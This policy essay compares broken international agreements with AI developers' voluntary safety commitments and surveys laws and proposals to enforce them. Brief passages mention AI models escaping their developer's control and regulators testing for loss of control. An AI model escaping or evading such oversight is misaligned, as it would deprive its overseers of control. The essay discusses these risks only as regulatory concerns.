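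History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?*, an opinion essay that blames Washington for much of the agreement's failure, quotes the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, on sanctions relief. He said that critics in Congress and the press also led the administration to "take the minimum interpretation of sanctions lifting". Officials reassured one influential Republican senator, "We are not opening the candy store."

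North Korea, as well as Congress, contributed to the delays. The reactor contract was late partly because North Korea objected to calling the reactors South Korean. Gallucci told Aoki that North Korea had been reluctant to allow an American office in Pyongyang because it feared spying. The Arms Control Association notes that North Korea also contributed to one missed oil deadline. In the U.S. Congress's *Recent Developments in North Korea*, a legislator whose support for the agreement had been "somewhat begrudging at times" said that North Korea's conduct had undermined that support.

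### Who broke it?

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with advisers split over the agreement. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had secretly been trying for about five years to acquire the means to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called this finding "the hammer I had been looking for". American diplomats confronted North Korea in October and believed it had admitted to the programme, which North Korea denied. The oil shipments stopped in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors on 31 December and restarted its plutonium facilities.

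The enrichment effort probably did breach the Agreed Framework. The agreement didn't mention enrichment, but it required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration between the two Koreas, which prohibited it. Stopping the oil was still a choice. Aoki points out that it made sense as a punishment but much less as a way to stop North Korea from building bombs, because North Korea could be expected to restart its plutonium programme in response.

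There are two common readings of North Korea's intentions. Bush said that the United States had kept its side of the deal while North Korea cheated. History News Network argues that North Korea turned to enrichment only after Washington had been slow to deliver. The delays began in 1995 and the enrichment effort around 1997, which fits the second reading but doesn't rule out the first. North Korea may have wanted a backup route to a bomb in case the deal failed, or it may have planned all along to replace one route with another. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, thought North Korea would have responded to a better relationship. Aoki leaves the question open, concluding only that the United States never tested North Korea's intentions consistently.

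The freeze held for eight years, so the agreement achieved a good deal before it collapsed, even if North Korea always meant to cheat.

### The Iran deal

Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, five other powers and the European Union on 14 July 2015. It agreed to limit its uranium enrichment for 10 to 15 years and to admit more inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it.

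Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The 42 votes against ending debate were enough to save the deal, but a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favor if every senator voted.

Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran twice went slightly over its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and then came back under it. President Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017, refused to certify it again that October, and withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits about a year later.

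The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the clearest of the three cases of a government abandoning an agreement that its partner was largely keeping. But Trump wasn't simply giving in to public pressure when he withdrew. He and other critics objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Supporters replied that these were reasons to negotiate further, and that leaving would free Iran from the limits sooner. A change in American interests is a weaker explanation, because Iran already had its missiles and armed allies in 2015, and Trump's defence secretary said in 2017 that staying in the deal was in the national interest.

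### Why inspectors couldn't save the deals

Verification did little to protect these agreements from domestic opponents, whose objections were mostly ones that inspectors could not settle. Japanese officers objected to the limits on their own navy, so proof that the Americans were obeying theirs would not have changed their minds. Inspectors in North Korea could confirm the plutonium freeze but could not rule out enrichment elsewhere. In Iran, they could confirm that the country was complying, but not whether the terms were good enough.

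Verification may still delay a withdrawal. Trump might have left the Iran nuclear deal sooner if Iran had been caught in a serious breach. What critics say after a favourable inspection could show whether other agreements follow the same pattern. If they go quiet, verification is protecting the agreement, but if they move on to matters outside the inspectors' remit, it probably isn't.

Slow benefits seem to weaken an agreement because they give opponents more chances to obstruct it. The United States got its freeze within weeks, while the reactors promised to North Korea were at least eight years away and the oil shipments needed new funding every year. Later talks among six countries tried to fix this by making each side's next step follow the other's, a principle called "action for action". Delays by either side then held up the other. In January 2008, North Korea slowed the removal of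 fuel from a reactor, citing a late shipment of Russian oil.

The Iran deal suggests that quick benefits aren't enough to sustain an agreement. Iran got major sanctions relief within about six months, but the United States still left the deal after less than three years. Few American voters or businesses gained anything visible from it, so few had a reason to defend it. At Bonn, by contrast, each government had a faction at home that wanted the promised policy for its own sake. How soon the benefits arrive may therefore matter less than whether they reach people who can defend the agreement at home.

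### Promises that outlive a president

The Agreed Framework outlasted Clinton's presidency by about 22 months, and the Iran deal outlasted Obama's by about 16. Both presidents avoided Senate votes they would probably have lost. Aoki sees a trade-off in leaving opponents out, which makes a deal easier to sign but can make it harder to carry out. Some members of Congress held up money for North Korea partly because they resented being bypassed.

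Senate approval helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a promise will last. The Senate approved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, and the treaty lasted 30 years. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. Agreements that can win two-thirds of the Senate also start with more support, and that support may explain their greater durability better than the vote does.

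### How far companies resemble governments

Putnam meant his account to cover companies too, and mentions shareholders as constituents in wage negotiations. A frontier developer's chief executive has to satisfy directors, investors and employees, any of whom could make a promise to rivals hard to keep. But a new chief executive rarely gets the job by campaigning against a predecessor's agreements, as Trump did in 2016. So a change of leadership should threaten an agreement between companies less than one between states, unless the company also changes owners.

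Companies are also subject to a state. Nobody could order the United States to stay in the Iran deal, but a legislature can make a company's promise compulsory and a court can forbid it. One election can also affect all the signatories at once if they share a government, as the Accord's do. The Accord also depends partly on its presidential sponsor.

It is also harder to tell why a company has broken its word. Putnam warns that a negotiator may pass off voluntary defection as involuntary by blaming opponents at home. North Korea could watch Congress argue over the oil money, but a company's rivals can't watch its board meetings. If a chief executive says the directors refused to allow a pause, rivals can't easily check whether the directors were even asked.

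## Backing voluntary promises with law

The law can make it expensive for a company to break a promise. A regulator can treat the promise as a claim to customers and act against the company if it was false. A legislature can require companies to publish their promises and follow them. It can also give companies that sign a voluntary code an easier way to show they obey a law, or it can replace the promise with a legal duty.

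### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under its policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company said, omitted or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
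3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital or bank may have chosen the model because of it. If the developer had said only that it "takes outside testing seriously", the FTC would have no specific claim to disprove.

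A promise about the future is even harder to enforce, because breaking it later doesn't make it false when the company made it. The FTC would probably need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or still claimed to be keeping it after it had stopped. Anthropic announced that it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which makes a deception case over its later conduct difficult. Materiality is another problem, since someone choosing a chatbot may not care whether its developer would stop training in an emergency. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can try to rebut this.

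The FTC usually settles with the company, which agrees to an order, often for 20 years, without admitting wrongdoing. A first offence normally carries no fine, but breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and eight years later, in 2019, paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies ("FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI", September 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The FTC can open an inquiry without having found a violation, and many inquiries end without a case.

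Deception law also does nothing about a company that makes no promises. If it were the only legal risk, companies would be safest making fewer or vaguer promises.

### Laws that require a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, Zhu notes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about whether a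 company is following its framework.

The duty to comply is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments, because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks California law. But the company still writes the framework, and it can legally lower a safeguard if it publishes the new text with a reason. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

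The legal duty may not apply to a company's existing voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so commitments that appear only in the latter remain voluntary. Zvi takes this as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company facing a penalty for each breach will limit the legal document to what it is sure it can do and put its more ambitious aims elsewhere.

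Zhu found that the compliance framework includes an itemised list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its hosting site, so readers can't check the list against them. Because companies' own accounts leave out most of the changes to their frameworks, Zhu wants the law to require a list of every change as well as a justification. That seems like an easy improvement, because a company can produce a marked-up copy when it revises a document.

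New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same developers as California's law but has a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations ($3 million) and a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents (72 hours, against California's 15 days). In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a blog post arguing for a national standard, lockestep1776 says this leaves California's deadline with no practical effect, since a company covered by both laws will meet the shorter one. This is slightly overstated, because the reports go to different authorities, but a company will rarely gain much by delaying its report to California once it has reported to New York.

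Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two laws as transparency legislation and says Anthropic supported all three. By June 2026, he thought such laws were no longer enough and wanted "more serious and binding regulation".

The fines are also small for these companies. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Several violations could add up, but a large developer would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the attorney general than about the fines.

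### The EU's voluntary code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by voluntarily signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which requires signatories to maintain a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office each update.

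By August 2025 the main developers had made different choices:

| Choice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |

Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the act and show by other means that it does, and the European Commission has said that companies in this position may receive more requests for information. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026.

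The EU code's legal backing gives companies a better reason to stay than the Accord does. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the Accord and have no obligations under it, whereas a company that left the code would still have the underlying legal duties and would lose the easier way of meeting them. The code may also reach companies that ignored earlier promises. Mistral had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025. If its models were capable enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, it would have to give one to the AI Office, though the public might still not see it.

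### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei set out principles for a federal law that would make much of the voluntary programme compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would apply only to frontier developers:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
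2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
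5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The proposed wait is about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself. This makes sense in the repeated game, because a company loses much less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

Amodei leaves the hardest part of the fifth principle to an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, and suggests no values for the thresholds. Zvi supports the testing requirements but worries that they would be ineffective. The major companies already test their models, and he doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

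Others think the plan is too weak whatever the details. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. Amodei replies to such proposals that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is also stronger against a compulsory scheme than a voluntary one, though the exemption for smaller companies partly answers it.

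### OpenAI's limits on capability

A few hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes these limits as "evolving", meaning they could rise as safety techniques improved and people's own capabilities grew. To pass the first capability threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

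OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 every time has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. But perplexity also depends on how the developer splits the text into pieces. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/16. If the word counts as one piece, the perplexity is 16. If the developer splits it into two pieces and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model is just as good at predicting the word.

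OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei still welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, which his fifth principle would also need.

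The proposals differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law with regulators who can stop a model, while OpenAI's statement relies on standards shared by the companies and names no enforcer or penalty. OpenAI has also sought a government role. In June it asked for a stronger CAISI, according to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), and Reuters reported in September that it was pushing for mandatory national rules. But without a law behind them, the limits in its November statement would have the usual weaknesses of a voluntary agreement and much the same antitrust risk as a joint pause.

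### Anthropic's draft bill

Turning a promise into a bill can also make it narrower. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

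Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They have a point about the word "imminent", since a model could give its users a dangerous ability months before anyone used it. The Seoul promise to stop didn't require the harm to be imminent, but nobody could enforce it. The government could enforce the bill, so a narrow power to block models may still prevent more harm than a broad promise that each company interprets for itself.

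The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. After the leak, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, and UA.News reports that the changes were to cover how federal and state rules fit together. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits over the harm they cause. Public criticism seems to have moved Anthropic towards a stronger position, although "primarily" and "most" would still allow a federal bill to override some state laws.

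The new Congress will take up AI regulation in January. Neither the proposed ban nor Amodei's principles had become law by early December.

### Laws that lawmakers undo

Legal backing can make a promise last only if the law itself lasts, and Colorado's AI act was replaced before it took effect. According to lockestep1776, the governor signed the act in May 2024, and the legislature postponed its start twice. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May, after the legislature voted 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, the governor signed a replacement without the original duty of care or risk assessments. The voluntary White House commitments of 2023 still nominally stand.

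The EU postponed some of its rules shortly before they were to apply. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law in force from 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). These duties are separate from the ones behind the Code of Practice, so the delay isn't evidence that the code has weakened. But it shows that companies can't rely on a date in a statute, and a company that expects more delays has a reason to put off preparing.

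In the United States, the larger threat to state laws is that Congress might override them. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* describes two attempts in 2025. The Senate rejected the first by 99 votes to 1, and supporters withdrew the second from the annual defence bill after public opposition. Trump then issued an executive order, and in March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to replace "fifty discordant" state standards with one national standard. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, thezvi objected that the framework would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act without putting anything in their place.

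Congress may well refuse again. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examines earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and finds that Congress doesn't typically override state law without a federal replacement. Congress is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can make a deal with companies that fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Such a deal could strengthen safety rules if the federal standard were demanding, or weaken them if the companies mainly wanted relief from state rules. A weak deal faces opposition from both parties. According to lockestep1776, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading draft in June 2026.

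A law is usually harder to undo than a promise. Colorado's legislators had to vote in public to change the state's law, while Meta once changed its framework by replacing a file. Laws also bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. Legal backing mostly protects against companies quietly dropping their commitments, and it helps much less when a company can persuade a legislature or the federal government to undo the law openly.

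### The case for waiting

Some caution about legislation is reasonable because lawmakers may require the wrong thing. Amodei says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency rules at first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. A company can rewrite a bad test within weeks, but a legislature may take years to amend a bad law. American nuclear power combines industry self-regulation with law, with the NRC's legal authority backing INPO's inspections.

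Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a compromise in which large developers would have to disclose how they manage frontier risks, courts would continue to handle harm under existing liability law, and states could not enact certain kinds of AI law for three years. The pause would give legislators time to learn, but three years is a long time in AI. Liability law also mostly acts after the harm, and a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not fully compensate the victims.

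The other main concern is the effect on small firms. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, argues that a patchwork of new state laws could make compliance impossible for companies of any size. A start-up that can't hire lawyers for every state, as a large developer can, may have to leave some markets. But a survey cited by Commonplace found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Thirty-three laws are still a lot for a small legal team, though few of them would apply to any one company.

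The frontier safety laws themselves put little burden on small firms. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the law's main duties, and Amodei's proposal would leave out smaller companies. With such exemptions, however, a company could train a dangerous model before it earned much revenue. A threshold based only on computing power would cover that company, but it would also burden a start-up that had raised enough money for one large training run and had few staff to handle compliance.
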